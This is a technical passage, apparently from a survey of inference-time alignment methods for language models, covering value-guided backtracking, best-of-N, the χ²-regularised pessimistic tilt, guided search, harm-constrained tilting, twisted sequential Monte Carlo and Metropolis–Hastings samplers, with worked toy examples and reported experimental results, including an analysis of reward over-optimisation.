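Rohatgi and colleagues tested α from 0.1 to 0.5 and generated 1,000 responses with each setting. GPT-4o-mini, shown pairs of responses in random order, judged VGB's more coherent than the mask's across a broad range of α. A larger, 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model also gave VGB's responses higher probability per token, and the gap was generally larger for longer responses. VGB's win rate in GPT-4o-mini's comparisons rose between 8 and 16 tokens but was about the same at 32.

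The walk deletes fairly rarely with these settings. If every token had the same chance of obeying the rule, six successes in 10,000 would mean a chance of about 79% per token. Setting α = 0.79 would then give exact values, and the walk would delete in half of its moves. With the same 79% chance per token, it deletes in about 39% of its moves at α = 0.5 and in 11% at α = 0.1. So a moderate amount of backtracking was enough to improve the text, but the experiment doesn't show what the best setting would achieve.

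Sampling with masks can also be slow. After an opening like "hamburg", the masked sampler may have to redraw candidates many times, whereas VGB can delete the opening. One masked response of 16 tokens took 148,251 steps.

### Longer responses and larger models

All of these responses have at most 50 steps, and the largest language model that generated them has half a billion parameters. The experiments therefore don't show whether VGB helps a large model through thousands of tokens of reasoning. If each step were a token, H² moves would mean 100 million moves for a 10,000-token response, even with exact values. Blocks of 1,000 tokens would cut this to about 100 moves, but each move would require several candidate blocks from the reference model, including a good one.

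Step counts also leave out much of what determines running time. Rohatgi and colleagues list the number of value queries per step, the reuse of cached computations and how easily the work can run in parallel. They acknowledge that VGB's benefits largely require extra computation, and they show an advantage in wall-clock time only on the parity task.

Follow-up work in 2026 has extended the idea more than it has scaled up the original walk. *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, by Golowich and colleagues, shares an author with the VGB paper and tests particle methods on competition math. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (Jeon, Vuong and Tao, 2026) compares its own walk with VGB and VGB's momentum version on repairing faulty bracket strings. The new walk can erase a token at any position, and it reached near-perfect accuracy in substantially fewer moves than either baseline. VGB can delete only the latest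 token, so it has to remove everything written after an early mistake to repair it.

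## When the reward for finished responses is itself an estimate

The backtracking walk corrects wrong value estimates for partial responses, but not errors in the scores of complete responses. When those scores come from a network trained on human preferences, V̂(y) only approximates the true tilt τ(y), and by the earlier derivation the walk converges to

π̃(y) = π_ref(y) V̂(y) / Ẑ,

where Ẑ is the average of V̂ over complete responses drawn from π_ref.

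In the toy case, suppose a learned score gives 1 to each permitted response and 0.1 to the forbidden 01. Once the walk has converged, one in 31 complete responses is 01, and running it longer doesn't change that.

The general theorem of Rohatgi and colleagues uses two error factors, κ for partial responses and a smaller one, κ_leaf, for complete responses. The bound on the number of steps is of the same order as with exact scores, but the walk's complete responses come within total variation distance δ of π̃ instead of π*. The guaranteed probability that a run ends at a complete response is smaller by a factor of κ_leaf. The probabilities π̃(y) and π*(y) differ by a factor of at most κ_leaf², and the earlier bound for consistent estimates limits the total variation distance between the two distributions to ½ log κ_leaf at any response length. Running more steps reduces δ but doesn't change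 the distance between π̃ and π*.

No other sampler could remove this error with the same information. Suppose the learned score is 1 for each of 00, 10 and 11, but the true tilt of one of them is 1.1. The learned scores are the same whichever one it is, so no sampler can use them to determine which to sample more often.

### How β magnifies errors in the reward

When the tilt is exp(r/β) and a learned reward r̂ replaces r, the error in the tilt is

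V̂(y)/τ(y) = exp( (r̂(y) − r(y)) / β ).

Overestimating a reward by 0.1 multiplies the response's weight by 1.1 at β = 1, by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by 22,000 at β = 0.01.

If every learned reward is within e of the true one, the KL-regularised score, measured with the true reward, is below the best possible by at most the smaller of e²/(2β) and 2e. Large losses therefore require large errors on some responses, but those responses can be very rare.

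For example, suppose the reference model writes a good response 10% of the time, with reward 0.8, and otherwise a useless one, with reward 0. The learned reward is right about all of them except for one kind of useless response, which the model writes once in a million times and which gets a learned reward of 1. The root-mean-square error of this learned reward is only 0.001. Sampling exactly from π̃ gives:

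| β | Share of overrated responses | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.007% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 18% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 0.015 | 86% | 0.97 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 99.98% | 1.00 | 0.0002 |

The ratio of overrated to good responses is 10⁻⁵ × exp(0.2/β). The reference model fixes the first factor, and the second grows without limit as β shrinks.

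This can't be detected from the learned reward. As 1/β increases, the average learned reward changes at a rate equal to the variance of r̂ under π̃, so it never falls. The average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of r and r̂ under π̃. This covariance is positive at first because the main difference is between good responses and useless ones, which both rewards agree about. Once π̃ has nearly eliminated the ordinary useless responses, the remaining variation in r̂ is mostly between good responses and overrated ones, and the covariance becomes negative. In the example, this happens at β ≈ 0.066.

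Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising an imperfect reward more strongly must eventually lower the true reward, and proposes a method, HedgeTune, for choosing how strongly to optimise.

### Keeping the best of N responses

Best-of-N has the same problem, with N playing the role of 1/β. In the example, the response with the highest learned reward out of 50 has an average true reward of 0.80. With a million responses, the average falls to 0.29, because the candidates then include at least one overrated response 63% of the time.

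Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this trade-off in terms of the reward model's mean squared error ε² on responses from π_ref. They compare best-of-N with any distribution q that one might hope to match, and write C_avg for the average of q(y)/π_ref(y) over responses drawn from q. (The coverage coefficient used so far is the largest such ratio, which can be far greater.) Up to constants and a logarithm, best-of-N falls short of q's average true reward by at most

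R_max C_avg/N + √N ε,

where R_max is the largest possible reward. The first term covers the chance that none of the N candidates is as good as a response from q. The second comes from errors in the learned reward. Best-of-N can return y only if y is among the N draws, so it returns y with probability at most N π_ref(y). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the responses it returns is then at most √N ε.

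Huang and colleagues also construct problems where the loss does grow as √N ε. Even with the best N, best-of-N can lose on the order of ε^(2/3), whereas the lowest loss any method can guarantee is of order ε√C_avg. For ε = 0.001, ignoring the other factors, these are 0.01 and 0.001. If the largest ratio q(y)/π_ref(y) is small, best-of-N with a well-chosen N does nearly as well as any method, but the right N varies by prompt and may be impossible to know.

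The benefit of more candidates also grows slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) models true rewards as normally distributed. In this model, even perfect selection among 100 candidates gains 2.5 standard deviations over a single draw, and 10,000 candidates raise this to 3.9.

### A more cautious tilt

Huang and colleagues avoid the decline by replacing the KL penalty. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument applies to any sampler π: its average reward error is at most ε times the square root of the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over its own responses. They therefore penalise that average, which amounts to a χ² penalty. The optimum is

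π_χ(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, r̂(y) − θ) / β,

where the threshold θ makes the probabilities sum to one. The weight of a response now grows in proportion to its learned reward above the threshold, and no response gains more than a factor of about R_max/β. The approach follows a principle from reinforcement learning called pessimism, which is to distrust high estimates where there is little data to support them.

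The algorithm draws N responses to estimate θ. It then draws up to N more, accepting each with probability proportional to max(0, r̂(y) − θ), and returns a sample from π_ref if it accepts none. Increasing N only brings the output closer to π_χ. Accuracy can still fall as N grows, but not below the guaranteed level. That level matches the best possible order, ε√C_avg, if β is about ε/√C_avg. In the example, that choice gives β ≈ 0.0003. Overrated responses then make up 0.06% of the output, and the average true reward stays just below 0.80. Choosing β this way requires at least rough estimates of ε and C_avg.

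Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic method with the language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, keeping the best of 8,192 responses according to the weakest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the unguided model. The pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, with a margin of error about as large. The pessimistic method had the higher average in eight of the twelve combinations of task and reward model, but most of the differences were small enough to be noise. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for each case but kept N at 8,192.

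They suspect the differences were small because the true reward was 0 or 1. If q is the reference model conditioned on a correct answer, q(y)/π_ref(y) is the same for every correct response. The average ratio then equals the largest one, and best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to optimal.

Pessimism can also fail. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) considers a stricter version, which gives each response the lowest reward that any reward function consistent with the data would give it. In one of the paper's examples, this rule gives two candidate responses the same reward of 0, so it can't pick out the good one.

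Huang and colleagues raise two objections to the usual tilt exp(r̂/β). Sampling from it by rejecting whole responses can take about exp(R_max/β) draws, and for some problems no β achieves the best possible guarantee. The backtracking walk can address the first objection but not the second, and because it makes small values of β practical, it also makes over-optimisation easier. But the walk works with any non-negative tilt, so in principle it could sample from π_χ, with max(0, r̂(y) − θ) as the score of a complete response. It would need value estimates for that tilt, which could come from a network that predicts the whole distribution of rewards, as in Q♯. Rohatgi and colleagues did not try this.

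### Best-of-N applied to the walk's output

Rohatgi and colleagues combine the walk with best-of-N in the result mentioned earlier for an exact reward of 0 or 1. The proof starts from the coverage guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a response drawn from π* is at most F times rarer in the walk's output than under π*. Here ε is a probability, not the reward error.

Let p be the average reward of π*. Responses that are both rewarded and covered in this sense have probability at least p − ε under π*, so each run of the walk produces one with probability at least (p − ε)/F. All N runs fail to do so with probability at most exp(−N(p − ε)/F). If N = F log(1/δ), this equals δ^(p−ε), and the chance of at least one success is at least p − ε − δ. (As noted earlier, the printed statement, Proposition B.1, has 1/F in place of F.)

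The result also assumes that the final choice uses the true reward. If the same learned reward both guides the walk and selects the final response, the selection compounds the walk's errors. In the example at β = 0.02, 18% of the converged walk's complete responses are overrated. Keeping the one with the highest learned reward out of ten returns an overrated response 86% of the time and lowers the average true reward from 0.66 to 0.11. Selecting from the same ten with an exact check would return a good response almost every time.

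### Larger budgets for guided search

Errors in the values of partial responses can also make a larger budget less useful if the search always keeps the highest-scoring candidates. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares beam search with repeated sampling from the same model, for two 7-billion-parameter models. It measures coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct.

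Search was ahead with one solution per problem, but with 32 it was behind in every setting, and further behind on harder problems. On the easiest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, search guided by a value network went from 11.6 points ahead to 3.1 points behind. On the hardest level, it went from 7.0 points ahead to 23.9 behind, or from 1.2 ahead to 32.8 behind when the training data excluded that level.

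In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the search at some step dropped every candidate that could still have led to a correct answer. Repeated sampling never drops candidates, so its coverage keeps rising.

Coverage is the relevant measure when a program can check the final answers. It is a weaker guide to how well voting among solutions works. The earlier study of long reasoning measured voting when it found guidance helpful at every budget.

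Choosing candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, kept at least one good candidate more often than choosing the ones the value network ranked highest. The gain was between 1.6 and 11.8 points, depending on the problems and the temperature, which controls how much the scores matter. The highest temperature tested did best on MATH as a whole. At that temperature, a score between 0 and 1 changes a candidate's weight by at most about 10%, so nearly uniform selection beat the value network's ranking. Yu and colleagues measured this one step at a time and did not report whether complete searches improved.

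A follow-up, Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, uses a value network with ten output components, which tend to disagree on texts unlike the training data. The search draws a random combination of the components, keeps the candidate that scores highest under it, and repeats this until it has enough candidates. An uncertain candidate therefore has some chance of surviving a low average score. Coverage on GSM8K was:

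| Method | 1 solution | 8 solutions | 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| repeated sampling | 52.9% | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| ordinary guided search | 75.4% | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| uncertainty-aware search | 67.8% | 87.5% | 90.5% |

The new method removes most of the loss at 16 solutions but still does no better than unguided sampling. The table also favors both searches by comparing methods at equal numbers of solutions, since the searches generate eight candidate steps for each one they keep. One solution from guided search takes about as many tokens as eight unguided solutions, which together cover 84.7% of the problems.

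Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) make the same argument theoretically in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*. They prove that the total loss of standard search grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while the loss of a search that accounts for uncertainty can grow more slowly.

### Scoring helpfulness and harm separately

Some developers train one model to predict how helpful a response is, r(y), and another to predict how harmful it is, c(y). The tilt needs a single number, and the weight given to harm is often a guess. Chittepu and colleagues derive the weight from a limit on average harm, in a method they call Lagrangian Reward Augmentation. They maximise the KL-regularised helpfulness score subject to the condition that the average of c, over prompts and responses, stays below a chosen limit. For some λ ≥ 0, the solution is

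π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) exp( (r(y) − λc(y)) / β ) / Z_λ,

where Z_λ rescales the probabilities for each prompt.

As λ grows, the average harm under π_λ falls at a rate equal to the variance of c divided by β. Because the average harm never rises, a binary search can find the λ at which it meets the limit. The search needs only a set of prompts and some scored responses to each from the reference model.

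The right λ depends on β. Suppose the reference model refuses half the time, with r = c = 0, and otherwise gives a helpful but harmful answer, with r = c = 1. To keep harmful answers to 10%, λ must be 1 + β log 9, which is 3.2 at β = 1 and 1.4 at β = 0.2. A small β also makes calibration harder, because rare responses dominate the averages. The paper's bound on the calibration error grows exponentially in 1/β.

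Chittepu and colleagues tested the calibrated weight with best-of-N and found λ = 0.6 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Smaller values broke the limit on harm, and larger ones gave up helpfulness unnecessarily. They say the link between λ and the limit is exact for methods that sample whole responses, such as best-of-N, and only a heuristic for token-level guidance. But the link is exact only for a sampler that draws from π_λ, which best-of-N does not do in general. A converged backtracking walk would draw from π_λ if it used exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β) as the score of each complete response.

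Even then, the limit would apply to predicted harm. If the cost model underestimates a response's harm by e, the response's weight is too high by a factor of exp(λe/β), so optimising against the cost model favours responses whose harm it underestimates.

The measured effect of λ depends on the evaluator. Scores from separate helpfulness and harm models changed clearly as λ varied, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the best-of-N responses hardly changed. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models. It may have been rating overall quality in both cases. But the separate models come from the research group that produced the preference data used to train the reward and cost models, so they may share some of the reward and cost models' errors. If they do, part of the measured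 improvement would be over-optimisation.

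## Keeping many partial responses and resampling them

A sampler can also correct for errors in value estimates without deleting tokens, by writing many responses at once. Sequential Monte Carlo, or particle filtering, keeps N partial responses of equal length, called particles. After each new token, it tends to drop particles whose value estimates have fallen and copy those whose estimates have risen. Statisticians and roboticists have used the method for decades. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, used it to make language models' output satisfy constraints, with about as much computation as beam search.

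All N particles start as the empty response. Each round then has three steps:

1. Extend every particle s by a token a drawn from π_ref.
2. Give the extended particle the weight V̂(sa)/V̂(s). In the last round, use the exact tilt, so the weight is τ(sa)/V̂(s).
3. Draw N particles from this set with replacement, in proportion to their weights.

After the last round, the method returns one of the N complete responses at random.

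### Why the intermediate estimates cancel

Each intermediate estimate appears in the numerator of one weight and the denominator of the next, so it cancels when the weights are multiplied. The product of the weights along a complete response y is therefore τ(y)/V̂(root).

Suppose N is so large that chance fluctuations don't matter, and that the share of particles at each partial response s is proportional to π_ref(s)V̂(s). Extending the particles makes the share at sa proportional to π_ref(sa)V̂(s). Multiplying by the weight V̂(sa)/V̂(s) replaces V̂(s) with V̂(sa), so the shares keep the same form from round to round. In the last round, the exact tilt replaces the estimate, and the shares become proportional to π_ref(y)τ(y). The limit is therefore π*, as it is for the backtracking walk.

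In the toy case with swapped estimates, V̂(0) = 1 and V̂(1) = 1/2. After one token, 2/3 of a very large set of particles start with 0 and 1/3 start with 1. The second round gives 00 a weight of 1, 01 a weight of 0, and 10 and 11 a weight of 2 each. Each of the three permitted responses ends up with 1/3 of the particles.

With a single particle, resampling has nothing to choose between, and the output is a plain sample from the reference model. Between these extremes we can work out the probabilities exactly. If every particle ends at 01, the method returns 01:

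| Particles | 00 | 10 or 11 | 01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| very many | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |

For larger N, the probability of 00 exceeds 1/3 by about 0.37/N.

Resampling also helps in the example where guidance arrives one token late. The late estimate is higher for particles whose previous bit was 1, so resampling favours them.

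### Values as twist functions

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, call V̂ a twist function. With any positive twist, the samples converge to the target distribution as the number of particles grows, but a good twist needs fewer particles. They show that the best twist is the value V, up to a constant factor for each length, in the sense that particles of every length h then follow the target's distribution over the first h tokens.

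Even with V, the weights vary when the tokens come from π_ref. In the toy case, an opening 0 has weight 2/3 and an opening 1 has weight 4/3. To make all weights equal, the sampler must also draw its tokens from the target's next-token distribution. This is next-token reweighting with exact values, and it makes resampling unnecessary.

Next-token reweighting can also supply the new tokens when the values are only estimates. The weight must then include the ratio of π_ref(a | s) to the probability with which the sampler actually drew a, and it simplifies to

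W(s) / V̂(s),

where W(s) is again the average estimate one token later. This is the reciprocal of the factor by which next-token reweighting distorts a response at s, so resampling corrects the distortion one factor at a time.

For a grammar mask, W(s) is the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows. In the simplified example, a string that starts with 0 must be 00000, so a particle that starts with 0 gets a weight of 0.45 for each further 0 and 10⁻⁸ for stopping. That particle almost never survives resampling if any other particle started with 1. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) applies particle methods to grammar constraints and to constraints on meaning.

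*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Feng, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses a different criterion to choose the twist. It keeps π_ref as the source of new tokens and, working backwards from the last step, chooses the twist that minimises the variance of the weights. For a tilt of 0 or 1, this twist is √V. In the toy case, √V puts 41% of the particles at 0 after one token, compared with 33% for V. The extra particles are useful because half of those at 0 are about to fail. Using √V instead of V lowers the relative variance of the last weights only from 0.33 to 0.30 in this case, but in the paper's tests on 500 MATH problems, √V̂ solved more problems than V̂.

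### Learning the twist

Zhao and colleagues train the twist by minimising, at each length, the KL divergence from the target's distribution over partial responses to the distribution proportional to π_ref(s)V̂(s). Training raises log V̂ on the beginnings of responses drawn from the target and lowers it on partial responses drawn in proportion to π_ref V̂. This direction of the divergence heavily penalises estimates that make good beginnings too rare, which are the errors that cause resampling to eliminate those beginnings.

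The method needs samples from the target during training. Rejection sampling can provide them if the reference model succeeds often enough. Otherwise, Zhao and colleagues use approximate samples, weighted by the exact tilt of the complete response.

They compared this contrastive method with other ways of learning values, using each set of values for next-token reweighting without resampling. They also fine-tuned models towards the same targets. The table shows the KL divergence from each sampler to its target, KL(π‖π*), for small language models:

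| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| contrastive | 1.11 | 0.55 | 23.9 |
| regression on the soft Bellman equation | 1.52 | 0.94 | 31.4 |
| classifier separating target from reference samples | 1.71 | 0.73 | 20.3 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 | 1.01 | 60.9 |
| fine-tuning to minimise KL(π*‖π) | 1.09 | 0.72 | 13.3 |
| fine-tuning with PPO | 0.98 | 1.04 | 19.4 |

In the last task, the model writes 15 tokens that should lead into ten given ones. The tilt is the probability of those ten tokens, which is usually tiny, and all the methods do much worse on this task. Among the value-learning methods, FUDGE has the largest divergence in every column, although its loss has the same optimum, V. The choice of loss therefore affects the divergence even among losses with the same optimum.

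### Measuring the error with bounds on Z

Particle methods also estimate the normalising constant Z. With V̂(root) set to 1, the estimate Ẑ is the product of the average weights from each round. Its expected value is exactly Z for any number of particles and any positive twist. With one particle, for instance, Ẑ is the tilt of a sample from π_ref, and the expected value of that tilt is Z by definition.

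Because the logarithm is concave, the average of log Ẑ is at most log Z. Zhao and colleagues add an upper bound, which requires an exact sample from the target. They run the algorithm again but force one particle to follow that sample through every round. The average of log Ẑ over such runs is at least log Z.

In the toy case with rewards and β = 1, the tilt is exp(r), so with one particle log Ẑ is the reward. Its average is 0.75 under the reference model and 0.89 under the target, and log Z ≈ 0.83 lies between them. The reference average is below log Z by KL(π_ref‖π*), and the target average is above it by KL(π*‖π_ref).

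With more particles, the two gaps are KL divergences between the distributions of ordinary and forced runs, including their discarded particles. In each direction, the KL divergence between the returned response's distribution and the target is no larger than the corresponding gap. So if the two bounds nearly meet, the sampler must be accurate. The lower bound alone is weaker evidence of accuracy, because runs that all miss a rare, highly weighted response will give similar estimates that are too low.

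In one test, the target was the reference model conditioned on writing a story that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of attempts. Drawing tokens from π_ref without resampling generally produced no such story, but with resampling, the bounds met given enough particles. Drawing tokens by next-token reweighting made the bounds meet with orders of magnitude fewer particles. Resampling then made no visible difference, evidently because the learned values were accurate enough to leave little error to correct.

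### Results on math problems

Feng and colleagues tested resampling with two fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models. Each particle was a partial solution, and each step was a step of reasoning. They resampled at most five times per solution, in batches of 40, and started only after the first 50 tokens. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by voting among 240 solutions. Its second row shows the best of three verifiers for each column:

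| Method | GSM8K, Llemma | GSM8K, DeepSeek | MATH, Llemma | MATH, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| majority vote | 72.5 | 86.4 | 41.2 | 52.8 |
| weighted vote, no resampling | 79.2 | 89.5 | 43.6 | 55.2 |
| resampling, majority vote | 78.1 | 89.5 | 44.2 | 55.6 |
| resampling, weighted vote | 80.4 | 91.7 | 46.4 | 60.8 |

Resampling alone adds about three percentage points on MATH, or 15 of the 500 problems. The further gain from weighting the votes reflects how well the value network judges finished solutions.

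Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, found larger gains over search. They gave each method a budget of 64 solutions and the same 7-billion-parameter scoring model. The tree search in the table runs several beam searches in parallel. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems was:

| Model | One solution | Weighted best-of-64 | Tree search | Particle method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 26.8% | 47.8% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
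| Llama 3.1, 8B | 49.9% | 59.0% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 70.0% | 82.8% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 79.6% | 84.6% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, tree search needed 128 solutions to match the accuracy that the particle method reached with 8. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, the particle method solved one or two more than the next-best method.

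These results don't test the cancellation argument, because Puri and colleagues resample in proportion to exp(score), where the score rates the whole partial solution. The exponentials along a solution multiply without cancelling, so errors in the intermediate scores remain however many particles there are. The selection is gentle, though, because with scores between 0 and 1, one round changes the relative weight of two particles by a factor of at most e (about 2.7). Puri and colleagues argue that this makes the method more robust than a search that always follows the highest score. Their results fit with Yu and colleagues' finding that random selection keeps good candidates more often.

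In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich and colleagues checked whether such averages hide losses on individual problems. They ran a 32-particle method with V̂ ratios 100 times on each of the 500 MATH problems, each time returning the particle with the highest final score. On the vast majority of problems, the method was at least as accurate as choosing the best of 32 independent solutions.

### What too few particles lose

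Resampling reduces variety even when all the weights are equal. Drawing N particles with replacement drops about 37% of them each round, and after about 2N rounds on average, all the particles descend from a single earlier one. With 32 particles and 100 tokens, the final responses typically all share roughly their first 40 tokens. Any one of them may still be close to a sample from the target, but together they are much less informative than 32 independent samples. This matters if the answer is chosen by a vote over the responses.

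A sampler can preserve more variety by resampling only when the weights are very uneven, and multiplying each particle's weights together between resamplings. It can also divide the particles into independent groups. Puri and colleagues tested this on 100 problems and found that several groups of 16 particles gave better results overall than one large group with the same budget. They also tried particle Gibbs, which repeats the procedure while forcing one particle to follow a response from the previous run. It had no marked advantage over a single run with the same total budget.

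The other danger is that resampling eliminates a good beginning before later weights can correct for its low estimate. Suppose V̂(0) is one in a million in the toy case and the other estimates are exact. A particle at 0 that survives the first round gets a weight of a million if it then reaches 00, which corrects for the low estimate in the limit of many particles. But with 1,000 particles, the chance that any particle at 0 survives is about one in a thousand. The backtracking walk has the same weakness in this example.

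### How many particles are enough

Golowich and colleagues give a bound for a finite number of particles. It requires exact scores for complete responses and the condition on averages described earlier: under the target, V̂/V and V/V̂ both average at most κ at every length. The output is then within total variation distance

κ H √(C_step / N)

of π*, where C_step is again the single-step coverage coefficient.

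If we weight each run's output by its Ẑ, the average over runs is exactly π*, up to the constant Z. The unweighted output differs only because Ẑ varies between runs, and its distance from π* is at most the average of |Ẑ − Z|/(2Z). To bound this average, Golowich and colleagues track a running estimate of Z that starts at Z and ends at Ẑ. Each of the H rounds adds a random error with mean zero and size of order 1/√N.

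For H = 100, κ = 1.1 and C_step = 2, a distance of 0.1 requires about 2.4 million particles. VGB's bound under the same condition on partial responses is far larger and guarantees only coverage. A second version of the particle bound allows V̂ to be far too low on some branches, and adds to the distance the probability that a response drawn from the target enters those branches.

Even when the values are exact, the error still depends on length. Suppose the reference model writes random bits and each 1 doubles the tilt, so that the target writes 1 with probability 2/3. With N particles, the method writes 1 slightly too rarely, by about 0.15/N, because each particle's share of the resampling weight depends on how many others drew a 1. With 32 particles, the total variation distance from the target is about 0.04 for 100 bits but about 0.38 for 10,000. Keeping the error small for responses of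 length H takes at least on the order of √H particles, whereas next-token reweighting is exact with one.

Golowich and colleagues remove this flaw by using rejection to resample. Their variant picks a particle s at random, extends it with a token a from π_ref, and keeps the result with probability proportional to V̂(sa)/V̂(s), repeating until it has N new particles. The probability of keeping an extended particle no longer depends on the other particles. With one particle, the variant is the same as next-token reweighting. If the values are exact, it samples exactly from the target distribution for any N.

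Another change makes the error fall much faster if every estimate is within a factor κ of the true value. After a complete run, the sampler accepts the output with probability proportional to Ẑ, up to a cap, and otherwise starts again. This removes the bias except in the rare runs where Ẑ exceeds the cap. For a total variation distance of δ, the method needs a number of particles of order

H κ⁴ C_step² log(κH/δ)

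and about κ² log(1/δ) runs. With a single particle, this procedure is rejection sampling of whole responses.

Golowich and colleagues tested which quantities predict the error in a case where the exact values are known. The reference model was a small Qwen model with one prompt, and the target was the same model with another prompt, so the value of a partial response is the ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts. Across 50 variants with 32 particles, the error was larger when V̂ was less accurate. In a separate test, it rose with the divergence between the reference model and the target. They measured error only by comparing average log-probabilities under the two prompts, and two different distributions could have the same averages. The χ² divergences were also far larger than the number of particles, so the bounds guaranteed nothing, but the method still worked better than best-of-N.

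On ten MATH problems, making the value network's scores more extreme often increased accuracy even though it also increased the χ² divergence. Golowich and colleagues suspect that extreme scores remove wrong solutions more effectively but also lose some kinds of correct ones. This would explain both results, because losing correct solutions moves the sampled distribution further from π*, while removing wrong ones raises accuracy.

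### A limit on choosing without looking ahead

All these methods use only estimates for texts up to the current length to choose which particles to keep. Golowich and colleagues prove that no such method with a fixed number of particles can work on every problem, even if C_step is 2 and every estimate is accurate to within a factor of about 20.

The construction nests copies of the late-guidance example. The evidence about one bit arrives only after a stretch of further bits. If all N particles have the same value for that bit before the evidence arrives, that value is a guess. If the sampler keeps both values, at most N − 1 particles have the correct one, and the stretch contains a problem on which N − 1 particles fail.

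The required number of particles grows very slowly, as log H/(4 log log H), which is still below 2 for a million tokens. The result therefore rules out a constant number in theory, but gives little guidance on how many a practical system needs. The backtracking walk isn't subject to this limit because it can return to an early token after seeing later estimates.

### The walk as a family tree

Golowich and colleagues describe a particle method in which each particle s independently has a random number of children, W(s)/V̂(s) on average, and next-token reweighting chooses each child's new token. They prove that this method and VGB can generate exactly the same collection of partial responses, if we count VGB's visit to a partial response only when it arrives from that response's parent.

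VGB and the particle method both build a random tree of partial responses. VGB follows one branch at a time and backs up when the branch ends, while the particle method produces all partial responses of the same length at once. With exact values, each particle has one child on average, and a tree that starts from one empty response reaches length H with probability 1/(H + 1). It takes about H such trees to produce a complete response, and each tree has H + 1 particles on average, so the total number of particles is of order H², like the number of moves in VGB's walk.

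The particle method needs only H rounds, because it can process all the particles of one length in parallel. The version that accepts runs in proportion to Ẑ has a similar advantage. If κ and C_step stay fixed, it uses on the order of H particles for H rounds, up to logarithmic factors, which is about as much total work as VGB does. But VGB must take its H² steps one after another. For 1,000 tokens, it needs millions of consecutive steps rather than thousands of consecutive rounds.

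The time saving depends on having enough memory and processors for all the particles. Copies can share stored computations for their common text, and Puri and colleagues estimate that generation then takes about as much computation as writing N complete responses. When steps vary in length, as in Feng and colleagues' experiments, particles with short steps have to wait for those with long ones. A user has to choose N before a particle run begins, but can keep VGB running if the result is not yet accurate enough.

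## Markov chains over complete and partly masked responses

The backtracking walk and the particle methods both need value estimates for partial responses. A Markov chain over complete responses needs only the exact tilt. Such chains usually cut the current response at some position and let the model rewrite everything after the cut.

### Cutting a response and rewriting the rest

Suppose every response has H tokens. From the current response y, one step works as follows:

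1. Pick a position i between 1 and H uniformly at random.
2. Keep the first i − 1 tokens and draw the rest from π_ref, which gives a proposal y′.
3. Move to y′ with probability min(1, τ(y′)/τ(y)), and otherwise stay at y.

This is a case of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which turns almost any way of proposing moves into a chain with a chosen stationary distribution. If q(y′ | y) is the chance of proposing y′ from y, the general rule accepts with probability

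min( 1, π*(y′) q(y | y′) / (π*(y) q(y′ | y)) ).

The unknown constant Z cancels in this ratio. Here the probabilities under π_ref cancel too, which leaves only the tilts.

To prove that π* is stationary, we can check detailed balance for each cut separately. Let s be the beginning that y and y′ share. In the long run, the flow from y to y′ through this cut is

π*(y) × (1/H) × π_ref(y′ | s) × min(1, τ(y′)/τ(y)).

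Since π*(y) = π_ref(s) π_ref(y | s) τ(y)/Z, this equals

π_ref(s) π_ref(y | s) π_ref(y′ | s) min(τ(y), τ(y′)) / (HZ),

which stays the same if we swap y and y′. The chain can reach every response that the target permits, because it sometimes cuts at the first position.

If responses differ in length, the chance of picking a given cut is 1/|y| from y but 1/|y′| from y′. The acceptance probability must therefore be min(1, τ(y′)|y| / (τ(y)|y′|)). Without this correction, the chain would converge to a distribution proportional to each response's target probability times its length.

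In the toy case, the chain leaves 00 with probability 1/4 per step and returns to it from 10 or 11 with probability 1/8, so each step removes 3/8 of the remaining error in the share of 00.

### Early tokens rarely change

For longer responses, the chain can be very slow. Suppose the tilt is 1 for responses that obey a rule and 0 for all others. To redraw the first token, the chain must cut at position 1, which has probability 1/H, and the new response must obey the rule, which has probability Z. This happens once every H/Z steps on average, whereas rejection sampling produces an entirely new response every 1/Z draws on average.

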